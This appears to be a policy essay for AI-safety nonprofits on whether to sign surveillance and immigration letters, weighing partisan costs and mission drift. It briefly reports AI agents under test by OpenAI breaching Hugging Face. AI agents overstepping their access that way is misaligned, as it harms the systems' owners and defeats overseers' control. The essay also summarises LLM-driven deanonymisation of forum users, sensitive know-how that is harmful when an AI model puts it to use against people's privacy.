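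Humans First shows how quickly a broad alliance can fall apart. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) describes how the group brought together Trump supporters and left-wing activists at a meeting in New York in March. A month later, the group relaunched as an organization of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader, Amy Kremer, said the original idea was great in theory, but that the left and the right work differently and do not even share a vocabulary.

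The group also has a credibility problem because of its origins. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety with early money from a foundation close to effective altruism, and some of Trump's allies suspect it is a front for wealthy donors. Kremer says it was independent by the time she joined and takes no money from the donor they have in mind. Whether or not the suspicion is fair, an alliance meant to reassure people can make them more wary if they think one partner secretly built it. A frontier-risk group that pays for a coalition or helps create one should say so from the start.

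Alliances are safer when the members ask for a specific change in the law. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive Public Citizen could both sign the September letter because their request to the Senate was spelled out in the text. The March letter had one demand, so a signer did not have to share the other 132 organizations' politics or their views on AI. Such an alliance is narrow and may end with the vote, but its members are unlikely to misunderstand what their partners are asking for.

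### Making the estimate

Before the board counts new allies as a benefit, the director should write down which organizations the group wants help from and what it wants them to do. The board can later check whether the group got "CDT's comments on our proposal for identity checks at cloud companies," but "better relations with civil-liberties groups" is too vague to check.

The director can then read what each organization has published on the subject and call someone there to ask whether a signature would matter. The organization may already have plenty of names and prefer two days of an engineer's time to explain how an agency could use a language model on location data. For a group with technical staff, that would be a better offer than a signature, and it would do more to show that the group takes present harms seriously.

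If nobody can name an ally who would act differently, the board should value this benefit at zero and decide on the other grounds. If the group signs, someone should record what it later asks of its new partners and how they respond. After a year, the board would know more about whether partners reciprocate than anyone can learn from comparing public lists.

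## Estimating the partisan cost, above all on immigration

A group that takes a position on surveillance can look aligned with one party and lose access to the other or its trust. This risk varies a great deal between surveillance issues. Republicans and Democrats have worked together to ban government purchases of personal data, but no Republican helped introduce the 2026 bill that would stop immigration agents from using facial recognition.

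### Four checks before signing

A director can estimate the exposure in an hour or two from public documents, by checking four things:

- **Sponsors:** count the sponsors of any related bill from each party. A lone sponsor from the other party is weak reassurance, because some legislators often break with their colleagues.
- **Other signers:** read the list as a suspicious aide to the other party would. Note how many organizations she would regard as friendly, and how many campaign against her boss.
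- **Wording:** mark every phrase that names a president or a party, or accuses someone of bad motives. Then ask whether the text would still make sense if the other party held the White House.
- **Polling by party:** find out how each party's supporters answer a question about the specific request. The overall figure can mislead. If the two parties were equal in size, 76 percent support could mean 76 percent in each, or 97 percent in one and 55 percent in the other.

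The checks can give different results. Legislators' staff probably care most about sponsors and wording, while a hostile journalist will go through the list of signers. A board should give more weight to whichever audience its plans depend on.

### Exposure on data purchases

Members of both parties have sponsored reform bills that include the data broker ban. The signers of the March letter make the ban look more partisan. Demand Progress's press release listed the Future of Life Institute alongside MoveOn and Indivisible, two progressive organizations that campaign against Republicans. The letter's wording is not a problem, because the signers did not mention the president.

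The polling is incomplete. Sharma (2026), who runs the advocacy group NextGen Competition, cites a survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation. In it, 76 percent of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology for surveilling citizens. Sharma writes that this agreement crosses party lines but gives no figures for either party. The question also fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic better than it fits data brokers, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has taken a side on surveillance. A board that wants to rely on the poll should ask for the results by party and the exact question.

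Supporting the ban seems to carry a small partisan risk, mostly from the other names on the letter. A group can reduce it by asking the organizer to recruit a conservative signer. Young Americans for Liberty signed the February letter, so this is a realistic request.

### Exposure on immigration enforcement

Two requests from early 2026 show how different immigration is. In one, a letter to Congress dated 20 January, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future (2026) published a call with more than 40 signers. The signers asked lawmakers to block any funding bill for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that included money for ICE. Failing that, they asked Congress to restrict ICE's spending severely and to impose a complete moratorium on its purchase and use of surveillance technology. The moratorium would cover license plate readers, data brokers' databases, spyware, drones, facial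 recognition, phone tracking and tools that monitor social media.

The main demand was therefore for a budget fight rather than a privacy rule. DHS also contains the agency that helps defend civilian networks against hackers, so a frontier-risk group that joined out of concern for surveillance would have been asking Congress to hold up that agency's money too, even if it worried about AI-driven cyberattacks.

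The wording would worry a cautious board even more. The signers wrote of ICE's "reign of terror", called the deaths of three named people "executions", and dismissed calls for better identification, body cameras and training as "milquetoast". An organization that signed would have been accusing federal agents of murder, a charge it has no expertise to judge, and rejecting modest reforms that its own board might prefer.

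The signers include five local Indivisible groups and a chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, but no well-known conservative organization. No frontier-risk group signed, but many of the signers are local groups in Washington State, and the organizers may never have asked one. The ACLU, EFF and EPIC did not sign either, although all three endorsed a bill on the same subject two weeks later. A frontier-risk group that wanted to help on this issue could have chosen between signing and endorsing the bill.

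That bill is the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. According to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), it would do three things:

- ban ICE and Customs and Border Protection from acquiring or using facial recognition and other biometric identification systems;
- require the deletion of all data collected for those systems;
- let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties for violations.

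Its four lead sponsors and one of its two cosponsors are Democrats. The other cosponsor is Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. The announcement names eight endorsers, none of them a frontier-risk group: the ACLU, EFF, EPIC, Fight for the Future, Free Press Action, Access Now, Human Rights First and a center at the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition.

A group that endorses a bill does not control how its sponsors describe it. The announcement's headline refers to Trump's "Rapidly Growing Surveillance State", and Senator Ron Wyden called the agents "Trump's handpicked militia". Senator Jeff Merkley argued that the technology is dangerous in the hands of any government, which a Republican could also accept, but in the same statement he accused Trump of tightening an "authoritarian grip".

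| Check | Ban on data purchases | Letter of 20 January | ICE Out of Our Faces Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Both parties | No bill attached | Five Democrats and one independent |
| Other signers or endorsers | 133 on the March letter, including MoveOn and Indivisible | More than 40, mostly progressive or local groups | Eight civil-liberties, civil-rights and human-rights groups |
| Wording | No mention of the president | Accuses ICE of terror and executions | The sponsors' announcement attacks Trump by name |
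| Polling by party | A related poll, without party figures | The signers cite none | The sponsors cite none |
| Exposure | Low | High | High |

The judgment depends on the bill's merits as well as its partisan exposure. The deletion requirement would constrain a lawless government more than a ban on data purchases would, so a board that cares about lasting tyranny could reasonably think the more partisan proposal is also the more useful one.

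A group could also get part of the benefit with less partisan damage by supporting rules that cover all federal agencies equally. A ban on data purchases, for example, would restrict immigration agencies without naming them. A conservative who supports deportations may still dislike the tax service or a future Democratic administration buying location records.

### What a group could lose

On AI itself, frontier-risk groups have recently gained allies close to the president. In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's supporters asked him in a letter to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before companies release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Humans First, which had relaunched as a conservative organization a month earlier, organized the letter. The signers compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting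 on the public.

That request is close to what many frontier-risk groups want, and it ran against White House policy. Axios reports that Trump's staff mostly believed America would win the AI race through light regulation, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. Pressure from the president's base is harder for the White House to ignore than pressure from his opponents. Coverage such as the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* also presented mandatory testing to conservative readers as a conservative idea.

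According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the signers included Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, two groups that work on frontier risk. They signed alongside Steve Bannon, Amy Kremer and dozens of pastors and local organizers. The Trump supporters accepted them even though both organizations had signed the March letter on Section 702.

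This is modest evidence that conservatives will overlook a surveillance letter written for both parties. It is weak evidence of how they would react to a letter that accuses ICE of terror. Axios also describes Steinhauser as a conservative activist, so his allies may forgive him for something they would hold against a stranger.

Boards should run the same checks on this letter. Its signers were overwhelmingly on the right, and they praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership". To a Democratic aide, it may look as partisan as the January letter looks to a Republican aide. A board that turns down one letter because of its signers and language should be ready to explain why it would sign the other.

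A group could also lose access to the administration, which matters because only the executive branch can act quickly on some requests. On 30 July Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter urging the Trump administration to investigate a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The signers wanted independent auditors to take part, and argued that the government had a limited view of what the most advanced models can do and had not released a clear process for evaluating safety concerns about them.

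Six weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had signed the letter asking for a warrant rule. A group still needs officials to meet with it after it signs such a letter, and nobody outside the administration can tell whether signing in June made those meetings harder to get.

Finally, a group could lose its best defense against the charge that AI safety is a front for liberal donors. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a polemic from the right, makes this charge against Humans First and the Center for AI Safety. It calls the donor Dustin Moskovitz a "leftist billionaire" and describes AI safety as a cover for censorship. The article is useful only as an example of the accusation. Signing the January letter would give such critics something more concrete to cite than a donor's reputation. But the article made the charge without a signature to cite, so staying silent on immigration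 will not prevent it.

Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, explains why such attacks are attractive. In an essay from before the midterm elections, he pointed out that there were no effective altruists among Republican politicians and no "AI safety senators", so the technology investors around Trump could denounce safety advocates without offending anyone in their own party. They had to be more careful about Republicans who worry about jobs or children. By this reasoning, the May letter helped protect frontier-risk groups as well as applying pressure, because people with standing in the party had signed a safety demand. Immigration is one of the issues on which those people are least likely to forgive an ally for disagreeing with them.

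### Experiments on what endorsements cost

The best-known experiment tested how Americans reacted to the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020 (Zhang 2023, *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*). In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 people online and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design. His analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

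Reading about the endorsement cut Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. These are large effects. Among people who hadn't read about the endorsement, Trump supporters already rated the journal's knowledge 0.39 standard deviations lower than Biden supporters did. Among those who had, the gap was about three and a half times as wide.

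Reading about the endorsement changed Trump supporters' behavior too. Zhang offered all participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. About 37 percent of the Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for articles from *Nature*, compared with about 23 percent of those who had read about the endorsement. The latter group also trusted American scientists in general less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations.

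The endorsement did *Nature* little good. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality rose by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. It also barely changed views of the two candidates.

Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust in it as those who were sure it had endorsed a candidate. People have long known where the ACLU stands on immigration, but they have no such expectation of an AI nonprofit, which might therefore lose more trust by signing. On the other hand, a frontier-risk group might gain more trust on the left than *Nature* did, because Biden supporters already trusted the journal, whereas many progressives start out suspicious of frontier-risk groups.

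But *Nature* endorsed a candidate, which goes further than any letter to Congress and which tax law forbids a 501(c)(3) to do. Zhang asks whether the journal would have lost as much trust if it had criticized the Trump administration in the same terms without backing an opponent, which is roughly what the signers of the January letter did. His experiment does not answer that question. He also measured reactions immediately, so the effects may fade, and he does not claim that they extend to other kinds of organization.

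Studies of scientists who advocate policies have found much less harm. John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist and a Facebook post by him, as a member of the team describes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The scientist kept his credibility when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made a specific recommendation. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that readers trusted him less only when he called for new nuclear power plants.

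*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) followed this up with 2,453 Americans. Each read an opinion article by an invented scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions gave only information, some added a mild proposal and some a divisive one. On flu, the mild proposal was signs about hand washing and the divisive one was mandatory annual flu shots. The flu mandate lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale. None of the other divisive proposals lowered it, and the one on severe weather raised it by 0.26. The mild proposals raised it by 0.28 points on severe weather and 0.29 on climate change, and made no clear difference on flu or marijuana.

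The partisan cost seems to depend more on what a group asks for than on whether it asks at all. The data broker ban is closer to the mild proposals, since legislators in both parties have backed it. Blocking the DHS budget is more divisive than a flu mandate, and it also involves attacking the president's policies.

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, gave 2,856 Americans a description of a protest against oil and gas drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist joined it. Joining did not lower the credibility of the scientist or of environmental science, but the scientist's involvement did not measurably increase support for limits on drilling either.

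Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* that Dablander and colleagues did not include a version with a scientist who stayed out of activism altogether. Thürmer and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments, with 491 and 636 Americans, and found what they call "small but reliable costs". Readers rated an activist scientist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than a non-activist one. Civil disobedience also reduced trust in the scientist's whole field. Ordinary activism, such as attending rallies, did not make the scientist less persuasive.

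Their review of earlier work suggests that the average can hide a party split. They cite a survey in which 67 percent of Democrats but only 35 percent of Republicans thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates. After the March for Science in 2017, liberals thought better of scientists and conservatives thought worse of them.

None of these experiments involved a nonprofit, a sign-on letter or the officials a group might lose access to. A White House adviser or committee aide, who deals with the same organizations for years, may remember a signature longer than a survey participant would, or may care less because she expects every group to have other causes. At best, the experiments support a rough ordering in which endorsing a candidate can be very damaging, divisive proposals sometimes are, and requests with broad support seldom are.

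### What silence costs

Some people who work on AI governance think the field has become too careful about politics. They argue that a few elected officials affect the future of AI more than almost anyone else, yet organizations that hope to influence those officials say very little about them in public. As a result, they say, newcomers conclude that politics must not matter much. Researchers avoid questions that would require them to judge the administration, and funders who want to appear neutral do not fund such research. Groups then plan as if the government will act normally, and its extraordinary actions surprise them.

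This argument is convincing as a reason to study government surveillance. A frontier-risk group that asks the federal government to license, test or inspect AI companies needs to know how that government uses the powers it already has. ICE's use of facial recognition is evidence of how officials treat an unreliable system when it gives them the answer they want, and of whether they cooperate when Congress asks for records. A group can study this and publish what it learns without asking Congress to defund anyone.

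The argument gives less support to signing partisan letters, and the people who make it generally agree that most organizations should stay out of party politics. They would rather have advocates with real credentials in each party, as large industries do. A group might employ a conservative whom Republicans trust and a progressive whom Democrats trust. At the Alliance for Secure AI, Steinhauser already fills something like the conservative role.

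Critics also say that silence looks like consent. How true this is depends on what else the group talks about. Nobody expects MIRI to comment on immigration raids. But a group that regularly publishes on government use of AI, and has criticized the Pentagon's contracts, will be asked why it has left out the immigration agencies. If the reason is fear of losing Republican allies, civil-liberties groups may reasonably trust it less on the subjects it does cover.

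A group can reduce this suspicion by stating publicly which subjects it takes positions on and why, before anyone asks it about a particular raid. It has to apply the same policy to both parties, because a rule against commenting on immigration enforcement would look like a pretext if the group dropped it as soon as a Democrat became president.

### What the midterms changed

The election of 3 November 2026 will give Democrats full control of Congress for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reported that by the next morning they led by 228 seats to 139 in the House and 54 to 44 in the Senate, with other races undecided. From January they will choose which bills get hearings, so offending Republicans will do a group less harm in committee than it would have a year ago.

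Losing Republican support will still be a serious problem when a bill needs to become law. Trump told the *New York Times* that he has "total veto power" and that Democrats will have to come to him. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, including 67 senators. Even if Democrats win both undecided Senate seats, they will need at least 11 Republican senators. Until January 2029, the administration will also control export licenses, federal testing of AI models and any negotiations with China.

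The risk of alienating Democrats has grown. Democratic committee chairs may ask why people from a frontier-risk group signed a letter praising Trump's leadership but signed nothing about his immigration agents. Other organizations are already courting the new majority. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, did so within two days of the election.

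The election also changes the political meaning of groups' earlier requests. In February, when Republicans controlled the committees, The Alliance for Secure AI and its partners asked Congress to call Pete Hegseth to testify. Boston 25 News' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* now names Hegseth among the possible targets of Democratic investigations. If the hearing is in 2027, a witness from a frontier-risk group may appear to be helping one party attack the other. The group can still testify, but it should offer the same briefing to the committee's Republicans and keep to what it knows about AI.

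The ICE Out of Our Faces Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A board asked to endorse the new version should repeat the four checks, starting with whether any Republican has cosponsored it. If none has, the group can ask the sponsors whether they would extend the limits to every federal agency, which would make it easier for a Republican to sign on.

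How much a given level of exposure harms a group depends on whose help it needs. A president would have to negotiate the international agreement MIRI wants, so a break with the White House would do MIRI great harm. Encode AI does much of its work in state legislatures, where the harm would depend on the state. The director should list the officials whose help the group will need in the next two years, then show the draft letter to a trusted ally from each party and ask whether those officials would hold it against the group. If the Republican ally says he could no longer defend the group to his friends, the board should count that as a real loss, even if it decides the position is worth it.

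## Estimating what the group would add to an established field

A position on surveillance can change nothing if other people are already doing the work, even when it fits the mission and requires little of the group. A group's added value is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. To estimate it, a board needs to know who already works on surveillance, what they lack, and what its own staff would otherwise do with the time.

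### Who already does the work

The ACLU is by far the largest of the civil-liberties groups. It spent $481.8 million in the year to March 2025, including $122.4 million on legal work and $35.9 million on legislative work, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). These figures exclude its state affiliates, which keep separate accounts. EFF took in $21.6 million in the year to June 2025, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026). It spent $25.8 million, according to *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc* from 990finder, which republishes tax data.

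EPIC and Fight for the Future are much smaller. EPIC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports spending of $3.4 million and lists 23 staff. Fight for the Future consists of two sister organizations, a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). Their filings, in ProPublica's *Fight For The Future Education Fund* and ProPublica's *Fight For The Future Inc*, add up to about $2.3 million, though that total counts some money twice if one organization paid the other.

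| Organization | Year | Spending | Staff | Main capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLU | To March 2025 | $481.8 million | 695 in the national office, 2,175 with affiliates | 550 attorneys; more than 110 lawsuits against the Trump administration in 2025 |
| EFF | To June 2025 | $25.8 million | About 125 | Lawsuits, software, and 46 briefs in other parties' cases in 2025 |
| EPIC | 2024 | $3.4 million | 23 | Lawsuits, court briefs, comments to agencies, model bills |
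| Fight for the Future | To June 2024 | $2.3 million | Payroll of about $1.7 million | Public campaigns |

The EFF staff figure comes from an encyclopedia article, *Electronic Frontier Foundation*, and the number of briefs from EFF's *2025 Annual Report*.

By comparison, the Future of Life Institute has more than 35 staff, which is more than EPIC has, about a quarter of EFF's number and a twentieth of the ACLU's national office. ProPublica republishes the tax returns of most US nonprofits, so a director can add a row for her own group in a few minutes. She should also count how many of her colleagues have worked on surveillance law, as there may be none.

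The field is less crowded than the ACLU's size suggests. The ACLU's annual report has chapters on free speech, immigrants, LGBTQ equality, voting, reproductive freedom and disability, but none on surveillance, and 40 percent of its legal actions against the administration concern immigrants' rights. EPIC's 23 people work on consumer privacy, online platforms and AI as well as surveillance. Probably only a few people in Washington know Section 702 in detail, and another one would be useful to them.

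A newcomer would need a long time to become an expert in surveillance law. In December 2025, 27 organizations sent the House Judiciary Committee a letter about Section 702 (Brennan Center, 2025). For each of the four reforms they proposed, they named an earlier bill or amendment whose wording Congress could copy. One reform concerns which companies the government can compel to help with collection. Congress widened the definition of those companies in 2024, after the surveillance court ruled that it excluded a type of company, still undisclosed. The signers warned that the new wording could cover the landlords of newsrooms and law firms. Someone who evaluates AI models for a living is unlikely to notice such a problem, let alone draft a fix.

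Other organizations have evidence that a newcomer could not quickly collect. Human Rights Watch's *Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse* (2026) documents cases in Minnesota in which immigration agents drove to the homes of people who had been observing their operations. EFF maintains a public database of surveillance technology with more than 15,000 entries. It is also suing over warrantless searches of license plate records in San Jose and over ideological surveillance of what people post online.

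The field already has plenty of signatures. Thirty organizations wrote to the Department of Homeland Security in November 2025 about Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app, according to Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups demand DHS shut down ICE’s Mobile Fortify app*. The March 2026 letter on Section 702 had 133 signers.

### What 300 hours could buy

An organization has a comparative advantage in the work for which it gives up the least other work, even if another organization is better at everything. EFF's engineers may be able to explain language models as well as a frontier-risk group can, but it would still make sense for the group to write the explanation if EFF's engineers would otherwise be helping with a lawsuit that nobody else can bring. The comparison also includes the work that the frontier-risk group's staff would give up.

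Suppose a group has 300 staff hours to spare, a little under two months of one person's time. It could become the 134th signer of a letter calling for a ban on data purchases and campaign for the ban. It could write a technical brief with a privacy group on what AI can infer from purchased data. Or it could work on frontier AI rules, such as mandatory independent testing of the most advanced models. The figures in the example below are invented, and a board should replace them with its own.

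1. A frontier AI rule is worth 10,000 points to the group's mission, and a ban on data purchases is worth 1,000.
2. Signing takes 10 hours, including a lawyer's review and a board discussion. The group spends the other 290 on calls, meetings and articles of the kind that other signers also produce. All of this raises the chance that the ban passes by 1 in 5,000, and half of that gain comes from the signature alone.
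3. The brief raises the chance that the ban passes by 1 in 500. This is ten times as much, because the other 133 signers cannot easily supply the same thing.
4. The same hours on frontier AI rules raise the chance of a rule by 1 in 1,000. Few organizations work on these rules, but the opposition is strong.

Multiplying each chance by the worth of the law gives the expected value. The table also shows how the expected value changes if the board thinks the ban is worth more.

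| Use of 300 hours | Extra chance of passage | Value if the ban is worth 1,000 | Value if it is worth 5,000 | Value if it is worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and campaign | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical brief | 1 in 500 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Frontier AI rules | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the original figures, work on frontier AI rules is worth five times as much as the brief and 50 times as much as the signature and campaign. This result depends heavily on how much the ban is worth, which is the figure reasonable people disagree about most. A board member who worries only about losing control of AI might put it at 100 points. One who thinks lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction, and that the ban would help prevent it, might put it close to 10,000. The brief is worth more than frontier AI work only if the ban is worth more than 5,000 points.

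If the group expects the president to veto any serious AI rule until January 2029, it might also lower its estimate of the effect of its frontier AI work from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. That work would then be worth 2 points, the same as the brief at the original figures. A director can improve her guesses about Congress by calling people who work there, but the value of the ban depends on the board's own view of catastrophe.

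Signing the letter and joining the campaign together rank last among the uses of 300 hours at every value in the table. They would rank second if the ban were worth more than 50,000 points, five times as much as an AI rule. The signature alone takes 10 hours and is worth 0.1 points, while 10 hours of frontier AI work are worth about 0.3. That gap is small enough for the board to decide based on how the letter would affect allies and party relations. If the ban is worth more than a third of an AI rule, the signature is the better use of those 10 hours. A group might therefore reasonably sign and then stop, though stopping gets harder once organizers start asking it to call Congress.

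Some people's hours are more valuable than others', which the example leaves out. The person who could write the technical brief may also be the only one who can answer a senator's question about testing AI models. If an hour of her work on AI rules is worth three times the average, the brief has to be three times as valuable to justify her time. A group with an engineer between projects would give up much less to write it.

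### What models can infer about people

The brief would be worth writing only if frontier-risk groups know something that privacy groups don't. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) is the best test case because it came partly from the AI safety field. Simon Lermen worked at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, and one co-author works at Anthropic.

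They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it who the person was. The agent named the right person in 226 cases, or 67 percent, and the wrong one in 25. In nearly all the others it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

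A larger experiment worked in the other direction, starting with known people and looking for their anonymous accounts. The researchers had 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They had a model summarize each account. Software turned the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar people had similar numbers, and picked the 100 accounts closest to each profile. One model chose the most likely of the 100 or declined to choose, and a stronger model checked the choice and rated its own confidence. When the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99 percent of accepted answers were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the matches. An older technique, which compares lists of attributes such as employers and cities, found 0.1 percent.

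These results overstate the danger to people who are careful. Anyone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous ones. In a harder test, they split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film comments into two sets and tried to match the sets. At 99 percent precision, the system matched only 2.8 percent of users. People who wrote more were easier to match. At 90 percent precision, the system matched 3.1 percent of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1 percent of those whose sets had ten or more in common.

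A frontier-risk group could help legislators understand the agent's errors as well as its successes. The agent named the wrong person in about 7 percent of the Hacker News cases, and the researchers argue that this rate should stay about the same for ordinary accounts, even though the rate of correct identifications would fall. If correct identifications fell from 67 percent to 20, more than a quarter of the people the agent named would be the wrong ones. An agency that ran the search on 100,000 accounts, at a cost of $100,000 to $400,000, would wrongly name more than 7,000 people. Campaigners tend to emphasize how well surveillance works, but a cheap tool that is often wrong may do more harm than an accurate one.

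The research is also less relevant to purchased data than campaigners might wish. Lermen and colleagues used posts that anyone can read, and an agency could still read them under a ban on data purchases. Brokers do sell location records, but identifying people from those records did not require a language model. The researchers note earlier work showing that four points in place and time are enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of phone records. AI probably adds the ability to connect the two kinds of data, so that an agency could attach a person's anonymous opinions to the address where their phone is at night. The researchers did not test this, so it is not a result of their experiments.

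The June letter on Section 702 would have benefited from a technical co-author. Its signers cited this research to claim that AI can do in seconds what takes a human investigator hours, but the researchers said AI takes minutes. The mistake is small, but an opponent's expert could use it to cast doubt on the rest of the letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation was among the signers, so an AI group's signature evidently does not guarantee that someone who knows the research has checked the text.

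A group could go further and test what a model infers from real broker data. The new evidence would be more useful than a summary of a paper that the coalition has already found. But the test would be hard to run ethically, since a successful one identifies real people who never agreed to take part. Lermen and colleagues avoided testing genuinely anonymous forum accounts for this reason, and they did not publish their agent or its instructions. A group doing the same work would need to plan for an ethics review and for keeping the method from people who would misuse it, and 300 hours might not be enough.

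### Usage policies and government contracts

Frontier-risk groups also tend to know how AI companies control what customers do. A company can list forbidden uses in a usage policy that becomes part of the contract, train the model to refuse some requests, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Each protection can fail separately when the customer is a government agency. The agency can negotiate the forbidden uses away, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. It can ask for a version of the model that refuses less. If it runs the model on classified systems, the company may be unable to see how the agency is using it.

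A legislator who wants to limit surveillance by AI therefore needs to ask more than whether a contract forbids it. If the contract allows all lawful purposes, who decides whether a use is lawful, and does the company ever find out? Can the agency change the model's refusals without telling anyone? May it load data that another agency bought from a broker? Someone who has read several of these agreements could turn these questions into reporting requirements in a day or two, whereas a privacy lawyer might first have to learn how a company enforces its policy. The February letter from the Alliance for Secure AI and its two partners asked Congress for regular reports on the Pentagon's AI and the rules that govern it, so a frontier-risk group could start by drafting a list of what those reports should contain.

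Privacy groups already have experience with AI and software, however. EPIC has an AI program, filed a complaint about OpenAI with the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, and published a scorecard for judging AI bills. EFF writes its own software, including a tracker-blocking browser extension with 4 million users. In his June testimony, Guariglia explained to a House subcommittee how developers combine a language model with other software so that it can act on its answers. He also warned that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is setting up a single marketplace where intelligence agencies can buy personal data.

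Technical help would probably be worth more to EPIC than to EFF. Most of the people on EPIC's staff list are lawyers, and none has an engineer's title. Its lawyers have already met the Director of National Intelligence's office to discuss the rules for buying commercial data. An engineer who could tell them what a model would infer from the new marketplace's catalogue would improve these ongoing discussions. A frontier-risk group that offered the same help to EFF might only repeat what EFF's own technologists had said.

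The group could also contribute money. EPIC spent about $330,000 more than it took in during 2024, a gap that a single funder could fill. If a frontier-risk group has a large budget but no one who has tried to identify a person from scattered data, money may be its most useful contribution.

### When one more name might matter

A good objection to this arithmetic is that a field with hundreds of organizations can still be one vote short. The warrant rule failed in the House in 2024 on a tied vote, 212 to 212, although a bipartisan coalition of civil-liberties groups had been pressing for reform. If the missing vote belongs to a member who has stopped listening to the ACLU, a 134th signer whom he trusts could do more to win that vote than the other 133.

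The groups best placed to be that signer have access that civil-liberties groups lack. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund works with national-security experts. A member of an intelligence committee who relies on the Fund's advice about chip smuggling might pay attention if it said that purchased data should require a warrant. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, whom conservatives know as a fellow conservative, could raise the subject with Republicans who would not meet with EPIC.

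Surveillance reform already has considerable conservative support, though. The 27 signers of the December 2025 letter included the Consumer Choice Center and Americans for Prosperity, the free-market group founded by the Koch brothers. Republicans have also sponsored the main reform bills. An AI group offering to reach Republicans on Section 702 should find out which ones Americans for Prosperity has failed to reach. Its access is more likely to be useful on the narrower question of how AI changes the value of purchased data, which those Republicans may not have heard about from anyone they trust.

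The 2024 tie shows that one vote can decide a reform, but not that signing a letter can win that vote. Members of Congress change their minds about surveillance for reasons that have little to do with letters. In 2026, for example, Democrats refused to renew Section 702 until Trump replaced an acting intelligence director. If a group knows which member it could persuade, a private call from somebody the member trusts would probably do more than a signature, and the member could change position without appearing to give in to a campaign.

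Access to policymakers also gets used up. A Senate aide who gives an AI group half an hour every few months will not add another meeting because the group has a second subject. If the group uses the meeting to discuss Section 702, it loses the chance to discuss testing AI models, and the aide may start to think of it as another privacy organization.

A director can test the claim that her group's name would carry special weight by asking the letter's organizer which member's office it would influence. If the organizer can name a member and say why he would care, she can call his staff and ask. If the organizer says only that a broad coalition always helps, the board should value the group's signature as one more name added to the 133 already on the letter.

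## Keeping the group from drifting off its mission

Mission drift is the gradual movement of a group's effort and identity away from its founding purpose. It usually comes from a series of small decisions that each seem sensible at the time. A board that approves one letter on surveillance, for example, does not think it is changing the organization's purpose.

### How one position leads to the next

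Suppose a frontier-risk group with ten staff signs a letter asking Congress to ban government purchases of personal data. The organizer then sends the group every new letter she drafts. The group can no longer decline without explaining how the new letter differs from the one it signed.

The director hires a policy associate who knows FISA to read all these drafts. The associate proposes more work on FISA, partly because she believes in it and partly because her job depends on it. She also makes friends in the coalition, who bring her requests that would never have reached the director.

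Then the group's supporters change. A foundation that cares about privacy offers to pay half of the associate's salary. People who read about the group in a story on warrantless spying join its mailing list, while a few national-security experts stop answering its emails. If the director surveys her supporters two years later about whether to continue the work, support for continuing will probably be higher than it was at the start, because the people who disliked the work have left.

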